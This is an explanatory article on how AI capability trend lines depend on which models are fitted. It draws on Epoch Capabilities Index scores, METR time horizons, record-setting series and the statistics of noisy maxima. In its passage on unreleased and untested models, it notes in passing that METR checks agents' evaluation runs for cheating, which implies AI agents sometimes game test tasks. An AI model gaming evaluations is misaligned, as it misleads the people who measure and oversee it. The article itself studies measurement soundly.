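# Fitting AI capability trends to record-setting models or to all models

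## What is a capability trend, and which sets of models can it be fitted to?

A capability trend is a line fitted to AI models' test scores, plotted against the models' release dates. Researchers use it to estimate how fast AI is improving and how capable it will be in a year or two. The slope depends partly on which models the analyst includes. Some analysts include only models that scored higher than every earlier model. Others include every model with a score, only one company's models, or only models that anyone can download.

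The measured trend depends heavily on which models are included. A September 2026 table from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, lists about 230 models with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale of general capability. Between spring 2023 and spring 2026, the highest score in the table rose by about 12 points a year, while the average score of newly released models rose by about 18. Both figures are correct, but they describe different sets of models. The mix of newly released models changed a great deal over those three years, so their average could rise faster than the highest score while staying well below it.

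### Two scales of capability

Each point on a trend chart has a release date and a score. The score is an estimate from a limited number of tests, so it has an error interval. In Epoch AI's table, OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) has an ECI of 126.2, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1. The top model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (June 2026), has an ECI of 162.5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8. Intervals can be much wider for weak models, such as DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, whose interval spans 31 points. Release dates are more certain than scores but can still be disputed. For example, the version of GPT-4 Turbo with "Nov 2023" in its name has a release date of 25 January 2024.

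The ECI exists because individual benchmarks, the standard test sets of the field, wear out. A test easy enough to separate the models of 2023 is useless for those of 2026, which all score near 100% on it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, get round this with one equation for the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$:

$$\mathrm{score}(m,b) = \sigma(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b))$$

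$C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. A fitting program searches for the $C$, $D$ and $\alpha$ values that together best reproduce the observed scores. Two models with no benchmark in common still share a scale, because chains of other models and benchmarks connect them. The calculation doesn't use release dates, so a steady rise over time is a finding rather than an assumption of the method.

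The ECI's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, so those two have no error interval in the table. As Epoch AI explains, an ECI value is meaningful only when compared with another model's, and a slope only when compared with another slope. In theory, a step from 100 to 110 is as big an improvement as one from 140 to 150.

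According to Epoch AI, the current fit uses 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models. Each model needs scores on at least four benchmarks, and if testers ran a model at several settings, Epoch keeps its highest score on each benchmark. Because Epoch fits all the models jointly, new data can slightly change an old model's score even if no one has retested it.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures capability in a more tangible unit, human working time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled professionals on software tasks and ran AI agents on the same tasks. For each model, they fitted a logistic curve in which the chance of success falls as the human time for the task rises. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that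 the horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works. Agents usually finish several times faster than people.

The intervals are wide here too. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision with more tasks, puts GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes (1.6 to 6.9) and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, at 320 minutes (170 to 729).

### From points to a slope

The usual way to draw the line is ordinary least squares. Of all possible straight lines, it picks the one with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. With release dates $t_i$, scores $y_i$, and bars for averages, the slope is

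$$b = \frac{\sum_i (t_i - \bar t)(y_i - \bar y)}{\sum_i (t_i - \bar t)^2}$$

For example, three OpenAI models have scores of 126.2 (GPT-4), 150.0 (GPT-5, 2.40 years later) and 158.7 (GPT-5.5, 3.11 years after GPT-4). Their average date is 1.84 years after GPT-4, and their average score is 145.0. In the least-squares formula for the slope, the numerator is 54.8 and the denominator is 5.31, so the slope is 10.3 points a year. All three scores are within a point of the fitted line.

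"Ordinary" means that every point has the same weight. A model with an interval 31 points wide counts as much as one with an interval three points wide. Points at the ends of the date range still affect the slope more than points in the middle, because the formula multiplies each score by its distance from the average date.

For time horizons, analysts fit the line to the logarithm of the horizon. If they fitted it to the horizon in minutes, a 30-minute error would count the same for GPT-4, where it is almost nine times the measured horizon, as for Claude Opus 4.5, where it is a tenth. Equal ratios take up equal distances on a log scale, so a quantity that doubles at a fixed interval forms a straight line. This interval, the doubling time, equals $\ln 2$ divided by the slope. METR found that exponential growth fitted models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than straight-line or hyperbolic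 curves did.

Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 212 days (95% interval 171 to 249), or a factor of 3.3 a year. Recent models have improved faster. With the revised task suite, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. In METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the capabilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

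A trend can be fitted to ECI scores without taking their logarithm. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score is roughly linear in the log of the time horizon, and that this relation accounts for 85% of the variation. Epoch AI notes that when it launched the index, about 5 points corresponded to one doubling of the horizon. At that rate, 12 points a year would mean a doubling about every five months, but the rate may no longer hold.

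Equal steps on the log scale of human task time may not be equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks barely get harder for AI as the time humans need rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A good part of the increase in time horizons since GPT-4 falls between 2 and 30 minutes, and a constant doubling time across that range would not mean constant progress.

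A trend's slope tends to be more reliable than the individual models' horizons it is fitted to. If the tasks in a suite are easy for their length, every model's horizon comes out too long, and the whole line moves up without changing slope. Kwa and colleagues give this as their reason for trusting the trend more than any one model's horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human task times through the whole analysis. The doubling times changed by less than 10%, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

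But the argument holds only if the error is the same for old and new models. When METR enlarged its task suite, the estimates for GPT-4 fell and those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131.

### Which models go in

A record-setting model is one that scored higher on release than every earlier model in the data. Epoch calls such a model "SOTA on release", where SOTA stands for state of the art. The running maximum is the highest score that any model had reached by a given date. Its graph is a staircase that steps up at each record-setting model and stays flat until the next. A frontier trend is a line fitted to either the record-setting models or the running maximum.

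Counting from GPT-4, 18 of the roughly 230 models in the September table set a record. Epoch labels 23 models as record-setting because it tracks records separately for reasoning models, which generate long working before they answer, and for all others. GPT-4.5 has the highest score among the non-reasoning models, 137.6, but OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, had reached 142.7 two months earlier. Anyone who uses Epoch's labels to fit a single overall trend first has to drop the five models that didn't set an overall record.

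A population trend is a line fitted to every model in the dataset, which includes only models that have been tested enough. Epoch makes a particular effort to cover models that might be near the top, and its four-benchmark rule excludes obscure ones. METR's data are even narrower. For its revised task suite, METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, 11 of them state of the art, and it skipped some of the others because they were too far from the frontier to affect the trend. A sample like that is barely enough to fit a population trend in time horizons.

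A trend can also be fitted to a narrower set of models, chosen by who made them or how they were released. One such set is open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. (The September table has no column for this, but the one in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* does.) Another is the models of a single company, which give a developer trend. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies partly on a developer trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) adds a compromise, "named releases", which are mainline numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the minor variants. This set includes flagships that fell short of the record but excludes the small, cheap models that lower an average.

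Seven models from the September table show how the sets overlap. The last column applies Epoch's definition of named releases.

| Model | Developer and release | ECI (90% interval) | Record-setting | Open-weight | Named release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, March 2023 | 126.2 (120.8–130.1) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Llama 2-7B | Meta, July 2023 | 98.4 (89.3–105.2) | No | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek, January 2025 | 139.7 (137.3–140.8) | No | Yes | No |
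| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI, February 2025 | 137.6 (134.9–139.4) | Only among non-reasoning models | No | Yes |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI, August 2025 | 140.7 (135.9–143.5) | No | Yes | No |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind, November 2025 | 153.1 (151.3–155.1) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, July 2026 | 161.6 (158.9–164.7) | No | No | Yes |

All seven models belong in a population trend, but only two belong in an overall frontier trend. Claude Opus 5 falls short of the frontier trend by 0.9 points, which could be measurement error. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b two days before GPT-5, which scored more than nine points higher, so anyone fitting a developer trend for OpenAI also has to decide whether to include all the company's models or only its best model at each date.

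### Three quantities under one name

A rate of AI progress may describe how fast the best available capability is rising, how fast the typical new model is improving, or how fast one organisation is improving. These can move in different directions. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini raised the record from 130.0 to 136.6, the largest single step in Epoch AI's table since GPT-4. Yet the models released that month averaged 119.6, down from 123.8 in July. Alibaba had released six coding models that month, the smallest with half a billion parameters, and they pulled the average down. Weak releases do not affect the running maximum, which changes only when a model sets a new record.

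Both series can hide an individual organisation's progress. Anthropic set the overall record in June 2024 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and did not set another until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. In between, its best score rose from 130.0 to 157.7, but none of the models responsible set an overall record. The population average includes those models, but combines them with models from dozens of other developers.

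## How is a trend fitted to record-setting models?

To fit a frontier trend to record-setting models, an analyst decides which models are eligible, sorts them by release date, keeps each model that scored higher than every earlier one, and fits a least-squares line to the models that remain. The steps before the line fit require decisions that a finished chart rarely shows. One of these decisions, the choice of a starting model, can change the slope by more than three points a year.

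### From a table of models to a line

In its September 2026 fit, Epoch AI tracks records separately for reasoning models and for all other models, and draws a line through each group's record-setters. Ten non-reasoning models set a record between March 2023 and February 2025, and their line rises 6 points a year. The line through the 13 record-setting reasoning models rises 14 points a year.

| Reasoning record-setter | Release | ECI | Gain on previous record | Days since previous record |
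|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | 136.64 | – | – |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.67 | 6.03 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 Mar 2025 | 144.63 | 1.96 | 104 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 147.06 | 2.43 | 16 |
| o3-pro | 10 Jun 2025 | 147.51 | 0.45 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.00 | 2.49 | 58 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.29 | 0.29 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.06 | 2.77 | 42 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | 155.07 | 2.01 | 23 |
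| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 156.22 | 1.15 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | 158.55 | 2.33 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 Apr 2026 | 161.71 | 3.16 | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 162.48 | 0.77 | 47 |

The line rises 14.2 points a year, from 137.3 on the day o1-mini was released to 162.0 on the day Claude Fable 5 was released. It fits closely, and the model furthest from it, GPT-5 Pro, is just over two points below.

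Epoch separates the reasoning and non-reasoning series with a hand-made list. It counts every model up to and including GPT-4.5 (27 February 2025) as non-reasoning, except o1-preview, o1-mini, o1, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the January 2025 version of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. It counts every later model as a reasoning model, whether or not it is one. This probably doesn't distort the reasoning trend, because a later model that answers without long reasoning is unlikely to have set a record. But it ends the non-reasoning series too early. In July 2025 Alibaba released Qwen3-235B in "Thinking" and "Instruct" versions. The Instruct version scores 139.0, above GPT-4.5's 137.6, but is excluded from the non-reasoning series because of its release date.

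The first model in a series sets a record by default because there is no earlier model to compare it with. Epoch starts the non-reasoning series at GPT-4, which it judges to be the first true frontier model in its standard dataset. The table begins 18 days earlier, with Meta's LLaMA-65B at 109.7. Starting the series there would add only one record-setter but raise the slope from 6.4 points a year to 9.8, because the added point is at the start of the date range and 16 points below GPT-4.

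When two models released on the same day both beat the standing record, Epoch keeps only the better one. OpenAI released such a pair on four days: o1-mini with o1-preview, and later GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, each with its Pro version. Keeping all eight models would change the reasoning slope only from 14.2 to 14.1.

A model is included in the fit only if it sets a record, however small the margin. Claude 3 Opus is included in the non-reasoning series because it beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points, while the first GPT-4 Turbo is excluded because it fell 0.2 points short. Both margins are far smaller than the error in the scores. Claude 3 Opus also has the same weight in the fit as a model that raised the record by six points.

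### One point per record or one point per day

A fit with one point per record does not account for how long each record stood. In its April 2026 report on acceleration, Epoch AI also tried two versions with one point per day. The *daily maximum* version uses the record standing on each day. The *daily interpolated* version joins consecutive records with straight lines and uses the value on the line for each day.

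Epoch interpolates because, on a staircase, more frequent releases can look like faster progress. Suppose, for example, that the best achievable score rises by one point a month, from 100 to 124 over two years, and developers release four models in that time, each with the best score achievable on its release date. Only the dates of the two middle releases differ between the rows below. The slopes are in points a year.

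| Months of release | Scores | One point per record | Daily maximum | Daily interpolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 6, 12, 24 | 100, 106, 112, 124 | 12.0 | 7.9 | 12.0 |
| 0, 8, 16, 24 | 100, 108, 116, 124 | 12.0 | 10.7 | 12.0 |
| 0, 12, 18, 24 | 100, 112, 118, 124 | 12.0 | 12.4 | 12.0 |

True progress is 12 points a year in every row, but the estimate from the daily maximum ranges from 7.9 to 12.4, depending only on whether releases slow down or speed up. The daily maximum stays flat between releases while the achievable score keeps rising, so the longer the wait, the further it falls behind. In the bottom row, the waits shrink from twelve months to six, so the lag shrinks too. The daily maximum averages 100 in the first year and 115 in the second, a rise of 15 points when the true rise was 12.

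The least-squares formula has a simple form for a staircase. If the series runs for a time $T$ and the record rises by $\Delta_i$ at time $t_i$, the slope is very nearly

$$b = \frac{6}{T^3}\sum_i \Delta_i\, t_i\,(T - t_i)$$

A step in the middle of the period affects the fitted slope most, because $t_i(T-t_i)$ is largest there, and a step on the last day has almost no effect. So if the data stop at the newest record, that record barely changes a daily-maximum fit, but it has a lot of leverage in a fit with one point per record.

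In the toy example, all the records lie on one straight line, so the per-record and interpolated slopes agree. They differ when the pace of progress and the pace of releases change together, as they did after 2023. For the 18 models that set an overall record from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, the slope is 13.6 points a year with one point per record, 12.7 with daily interpolation and 12.4 with the daily maximum. The difference comes largely from the 352 days between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, when the record rose by only 0.3 points. Those days make up 30% of the period but only one of the 17 gaps between records, so a per-record fit gives them little weight. The 13 reasoning records came at a steadier pace, and their slopes are closer together, at 14.2 with one point per record, 13.9 with daily interpolation and 14.7 with the daily maximum.

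Interpolation also has drawbacks. It relies on hindsight, since nobody could use a model with the interpolated score on a day halfway between two records. Someone who wants to know what the best available model could do on a given day needs the staircase. Daily data also turn eighteen records into more than a thousand points without adding information, so a standard error calculated as if those points were independent would be far too small. To check whether its ranking of curves was stable, Epoch removed daily data in contiguous blocks of 10% rather than one day at a time, which partly addresses this problem. It found that its high-level conclusions held under every treatment.

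### The wait since the last record

A fit to records uses the dates on which records fell, but not the time that has passed since the last one. Epoch AI's September table has 20 models released after Claude Fable 5, the latest on 13 August 2026, and none beat Fable 5's score of 162.48. Meanwhile the trend line, which Epoch extends past the last record, had risen to 164.48, two points above the highest score in the table.

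This isn't strong evidence that progress had slowed. Epoch publishes a 90% prediction interval for the next record-setting model, and for 13 August it runs from 161.24 to 169.87. To build it, Epoch refits the line in each of 500 resampled versions of the index and then allows for the scatter of models around the line. The probability that the next record-setter scores below a given value at time $t$ is the average over the $D = 500$ refits:

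$$F(\mathrm{ECI}\mid t) = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} F_{\nu_d}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{ECI} - a_d - b_d t}{s_d}\right)$$

Here $a_d$ and $b_d$ are the intercept and slope in refit $d$, $s_d$ is the typical size of the misses, and $F_{\nu_d}$ is the cumulative distribution function of the Student-$t$ distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails for small samples.

The formula doesn't depend on the current record or how long it has stood. The lower end of the interval for 13 August is more than a point below Claude Fable 5's score, but a new record-setter would have to score above Claude Fable 5.

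The gaps between records in the table average 53 days. By 13 August the wait had reached 65 days, longer than any gap since April 2025 but well short of the first two gaps. As a rough guide, if records arrived at random at the average rate, about three in ten waits would last at least 65 days.

Because the fit leaves out the wait for a new record, its slope can change abruptly when the wait ends. If no model had beaten Claude Fable 5 until one scored 163.0 on 31 December 2026, the reasoning slope would have stayed at 14.2 points a year for more than six months and then dropped to 12.5 in a day. With a daily maximum carried forward to the present, the slope changes slowly during a wait. Carrying the reasoning series forward from 9 June to 13 August lowers its slope from 14.7 to 14.6. With daily interpolation, the slope doesn't change until there is a new record to interpolate to.

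The record then rose a lot, to 174 in November 2026 with Claude Fable 5.2, according to Globaia's *The Acceleration*, a site that charts the running maximum from Epoch's data. Epoch's September trend line, extended to 12 November, gives 168.0, with 174.0 as the upper end of its interval. This is only a rough comparison because Epoch had refitted the index in the meantime, lowering GPT-4's score, for instance, from 126 to 122.

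Statisticians call an unfinished wait a censored observation: the next gap is known to be at least 65 days, though not how long it will be. Using that information requires a model of when records fall as well as how large they are. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, built one. Most of their data came from speedrunning, in which players compete to finish a video game as fast as possible, because its record lists are much longer than those of AI benchmarks. They had 1,731 world records in 25 categories. For the time $T_n$ of the $n$th record in a category they fitted

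$$\log(T_{n+1} - T_n) = \zeta + \gamma n + \varepsilon$$

If the estimate of $\gamma$ was positive, meaning that gaps were lengthening, they simulated future gaps from this equation. Otherwise, they drew gaps at random from the past ones, so that the forecast gaps wouldn't keep shrinking without limit. Combined with a separate model of the size of improvements, this method predicted world records eight weeks ahead with a mean error of 3.17%, compared with 3.99% for a forecast of no change. They tested only the model of improvement sizes on AI benchmarks, not the timing model.

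Erdil and Sevilla's finding about the gaps between records does cover both fields. A simple theory of records treats each attempt as a random draw from a fixed distribution. A record in the top 10% of the distribution takes about ten attempts to beat. The new record is on average in the top 5%, so the next takes about twenty. If attempts come at a constant rate, the theory predicts that each gap will be about 2.7 times as long as the one before. Erdil and Sevilla rejected this theory outright, because the gaps in their data were roughly constant or grew slowly. Epoch's reasoning series fits it just as poorly. The first gap was 96 days, so the theory predicts a third gap of around 700 days, but the third gap was 16 days. AI developers don't draw from a fixed distribution, because each generation of models builds on the last.

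The next record's improvement over the last is much harder to predict than the average improvement. In Erdil and Sevilla's dataset of 1,552 improvements on AI benchmarks, improvements tended to shrink as records accumulated, but their sizes varied so much that about one in fifty could be ten times the recent norm.

### Unreleased, costly and untested models

Removing a record-setting model from the data lowers the record until a later model passes the removed model's score, and other models can become record-setters in its place.

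OpenAI's Pro tiers spend more computation on each answer and cost much more to use than the standard versions. They account for five of the 13 record-setting reasoning models. Without them, the standard GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 become record-setters, the series shrinks to 11 models, and the slope drops from 14.2 to 13.2 points a year. This happens because Pro's advantage over the standard version has grown. GPT-5 Pro, in October 2025, scored 0.3 points more than GPT-5, while GPT-5.5 Pro, in April 2026, scored 3.0 points more than GPT-5.5. The higher slope therefore partly reflects how much extra computation OpenAI was willing to sell per answer, which should be included only if the trend is meant to track the best result available at any price, rather than what most users get.

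GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 in July, and another three points would have set a record. The table lists no Pro version of the model, so a missing entry could explain part of the summer's wait for a new record.

Whether a model counts as released isn't always clear either. Because Claude Mythos Preview showed a large increase in capabilities, Anthropic gave it only to a limited set of partners, for defensive cybersecurity work. Epoch's September table leaves it out, but in May 2026 METR added an early version to its page of time horizons for public frontier models. The same page lists GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a measurement, while Epoch's table includes it with a score higher than everything before it, apart from GPT-5.5 Pro. The two datasets therefore had different models at the top in spring 2026.

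METR warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. It tries to evaluate notable releases, but its capacity is limited, and it gives priority to evaluations that inform assessments of the risks from autonomous AI. It also sometimes tests a model to answer a research question or out of curiosity. An evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. Staff adapt the software that lets the model use tools, run the model six times on each task, for about a thousand runs, and check the results for cheating. Once a model is public, METR publishes any estimate it considers reliable. The gaps in the list come from lack of time and from METR's priorities, and nothing suggests that it holds back unwelcome results. The gaps can still distort a trend fitted to record-setting models. If the model that set a record has no score, the record appears to have been broken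 later than it was, or a less capable model is counted as the record-setter.

Models that a company uses only internally are a harder case, since outsiders normally have no scores for them. METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 is an exception. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data on released and unreleased models, along with training compute, staffing and staff surveys. The published trend uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* (hugobowne) reports that this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and that its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's.

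Globaia reports that Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on this index before October 2025 and about 29 afterwards, a ratio of 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts Anthropic's earlier figure, from the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, at about 1.7. That figure is lower mainly because METR included newer unreleased models. A few extra recent models thus raised the estimated speed-up from about 70% to about 90%.

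Including other companies' models changes the result more, lowering the ratio to 1.4. Globaia reports that METR offers two explanations. Anthropic may have been behind the frontier in 2025 and since caught up, which would make 1.4 closer to the truth. Or other companies' earlier models may have been more closely tuned to these benchmarks, which would make 1.4 too low. Lorica notes that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also considered other evidence and judges that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

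Mowshowitz says that someone who looked only at the public models could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview with no change in the rate of progress, but that the internal models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart for several subsets of models, including public models only and the Opus line only. When dprkay allowed for both a jump at Mythos and a change of slope, the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one. This suggests that the internal models support some acceleration, but that its estimated size depends on whether the fit includes a separate jump.

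Unreleased models have no release date, so the analyst has to use another date, such as the day the company first had a working version. If the analyst plots older models at release and the newest ones at an earlier stage of development, the newest points are too far to the left and the trend line bends upwards. At 15 points a year, a two-month shift equals 2.5 points of progress. Two of the unreleased models on METR's chart have the same dates as public models, and dprkay thinks they are other versions of the same underlying models. The scores in those pairs differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the newer rate.

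Outsiders can't settle much of this, because METR had to leave out most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and said it was removing details that could speed up other developers. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the redacted material included a wide range of other evidence for acceleration. Two weeks later, Kinniment and colleagues used only public models in METR's next capability update, so METR's two November reports on the pace of AI progress have different rules for which models are eligible.

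## Why does the best of many noisy scores overstate the frontier?

A fit to record-setting models tends to select scores with positive errors. When several models are about equally capable, the one with the highest score is usually the one with the largest positive error, so the running maximum tends to lie above the true capability of the best model. In ECI data, this selection bias probably raises the level of the frontier by no more than two or three points, and it changes the slope by less than one point a year.

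### The size of the excess

Suppose two models both have a true ECI of 150, and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $s$. Neither score is biased on its own, but the higher of the two is. For any two numbers,

$$\max(x,y) = \frac{x+y}{2} + \frac{|x-y|}{2}$$

Suppose two models both have a true score of 150, and their measured scores have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation $s$. The higher measured score equals the average of the two plus half the absolute difference between them. The average has an expected value of 150. The difference has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$, so its absolute value averages $2s/\sqrt{\pi}$. The higher score therefore overstates the true score by half of that, or about $0.56s$, on average. If $s$ is two points, the higher score averages 151.1.

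The excess grows with the number of models, but more and more slowly. The highest of $k$ scores falls below a given value only if all $k$ do, so the probability of that is the single-score probability raised to the power $k$. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces the resulting average excess for equally capable models, which is $1.03s$ for four and $1.54s$ for ten. For 100 models, the lookup table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives $2.51s$.

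Models don't have to be equally capable for the bias to appear. The highest score is always at least as high as the score of the truly best model, and that model's score is right on average. So, for any set of unbiased scores $X_i$,

$$E\left[\max_i X_i\right] \ge \max_i E[X_i]$$

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) derives the same inequality from the convexity of the maximum. The inequality matters in reinforcement learning because a program that picks the action with the highest estimated value tends to pick one whose value it has overestimated. The two sides are equal only if the truly best option always has the highest estimate.

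The excess shrinks quickly as the models' true scores move apart. The correction to *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) works through a case with three options whose true values are evenly spaced. The last column of the table below shows the excess that matters for a frontier trend.

| Gap between neighbouring true scores | Chance that the best option wins | Excess over the winner's own true score | Excess over the best option's true score |
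|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.85s | 0.85s |
| 1s | 73% | 0.54s | 0.22s |
| 2s | 92% | 0.21s | 0.05s |

The last column matches the figures that Smith and Winkler first printed by mistake for the third column. The two columns differ because a weaker option sometimes gets the highest score. That score is too high for the weaker option but may be about right for the best one. A record can therefore overestimate the record-holder's capability and still be a fair estimate of the frontier.

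### Records without progress

New records appear even if no model is better than the last. Wergen (2012), in *Records in stochastic processes*, sets out the standard argument. If $n$ models are equally capable, each is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance that the $n$th sets a record is $1/n$. The expected number of records among 100 such models is

$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{100} \approx 5.2$$

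The last of these records is on average about $2.5s$ too high.

Suppose the 100 models are released at even intervals over three years and the error is two points. The record then rises by 5.0 points on average, 3.1 of them by the tenth model. A line fitted to the daily maximum would on average show progress of about 0.9 points a year where there was none. A line through the record-setting models could never slope down, because each record is later and higher than the one before. If new models were getting worse, the series would stop gaining new records.

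Epoch AI's table lists more than 200 models from GPT-4 onwards. If they were all equally capable, about six would be expected to set a record by chance. But 18 did, and the record rose by 36 points. Luck can account for only a small part of that.

More releases can also keep producing new records even if the typical model doesn't improve. *On the Records* (Berdahl, Bhat and colleagues, 2017) describes Yang's result that if attempts are drawn from a fixed distribution and their number grows by a constant factor each period, new records continue to be set at a steady rate. If the number of models released doubled every year, each year's models would make up about half of all models so far, so they would have about an even chance of including the best score to date. A list of records alone may not be enough to distinguish this from real improvement. In a detailed study of elite marathon running,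 Berdahl and colleagues found that the record data hid much of the structure of the underlying process. But AI researchers also have scores for models that set no record, and the average score of new models has risen too, which lucky top scores can't explain.

A lucky record can also keep later, better models out of the series. Suppose a record-holder scored two points above its true capability, and a new model is truly one point better but its score has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of two points. The new model must score more than one point above its own true capability to set a record, which has only a 31% chance of happening. When it does, its score is on average 2.3 points too high, so the new record is inflated too.

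This effect can be severe when there are many contenders. In *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, Møllersen and Holsbø (2023) simulated 1,000 classifiers (programs that sort items into categories), each with a true accuracy of 90%, on a test of 3,000 items. The best observed accuracy averaged 91.7%. A new classifier with a true accuracy of about 91.1%, which is significantly better than the others by the usual standard, would have only a 10% chance of matching that average best score. The other 90% of the time, it would appear not to beat the state of the art.

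A frontier trend in ECI has far fewer serious contenders at any one time, so the overstatement should be much smaller. Noise still means models missing from a record series aren't necessarily worse than those in it, especially where records differ by only fractions of a point.

### Bias in the level and bias in the slope

Suppose every record were two points too high. The trend line would also be two points too high, but it would have the right slope. The slope is wrong only if the excess changes over time. With $k_t$ equally capable contenders at time $t$, each with an independent error $s_t$, the expected excess is

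$$\mathrm{excess}(t) = e(k_t)\, s_t$$

where $e(k)$ is the multiple for $k$ models, such as 0.56 for two. More contenders over time push the slope up, and smaller errors push it down.

Steady progress leads to a roughly constant excess. Wergen reviews the linear drift model, in which true values rise by the same amount from each attempt to the next and the errors keep the same distribution. The chance that a new attempt sets a record then settles at a constant. It has a simple formula for one distribution, the Gumbel, which is a bell-shaped curve with a longer upper tail:

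$$P(\text{record}) \to 1 - e^{-c}$$

Here $c$ is the true gain per attempt divided by the scale of the noise. For example, if there are 30 frontier models a year, true progress is 12 points a year and errors have a standard deviation of two points, each new model has about a 23% chance of setting a record, which gives about seven records a year. The running maximum is 2.2 points above the true frontier by the tenth model and settles about 2.3 points above it. After the first few months, its slope is close to the true rate of progress.

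In real data, the size of the errors may change over time, and the ECI intervals give a rough idea of how much it has. A 90% interval for a normal error is 3.29 standard deviations wide. In Epoch AI's September table, GPT-4's interval is 9.3 points wide, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. The interval for GPT-5.4 Pro, released almost three years later, is 5.1 points wide, which implies about 1.6. The table below shows the expected excess, in ECI points, at each of these error sizes.

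| Equally capable contenders | Excess with GPT-4's error | Excess with GPT-5.4 Pro's error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 2.4 |

If GPT-4 had no rival and GPT-5.4 Pro was one of five equal contenders, the excess grew from 0 to 1.8 points. Spread evenly over the period, that adds about 0.6 points a year to the slope. If there were four equal contenders throughout, the excess fell from 2.9 points to 1.6, which subtracts about 0.4 points a year. If the number of equal contenders rose from two to four, the excess barely changed. None of these changes to the slope is large compared with the frontier's rise of about 12 points a year.

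The first case is closer to what happened. When GPT-4 came out, the next-best model in the table was 16 points behind. When GPT-5.4 Pro came out, five other models were within four points of it: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.2 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If all six were equally capable, the expected excess would add about 0.7 points a year to the slope, but they probably weren't. If their measured scores were their true scores, the expected excess would be 0.4 points, which would add about 0.1 points a year. The measured gaps probably overstate the top model's lead, since part of it may be luck, so the increase in slope is likely to be between these two estimates.

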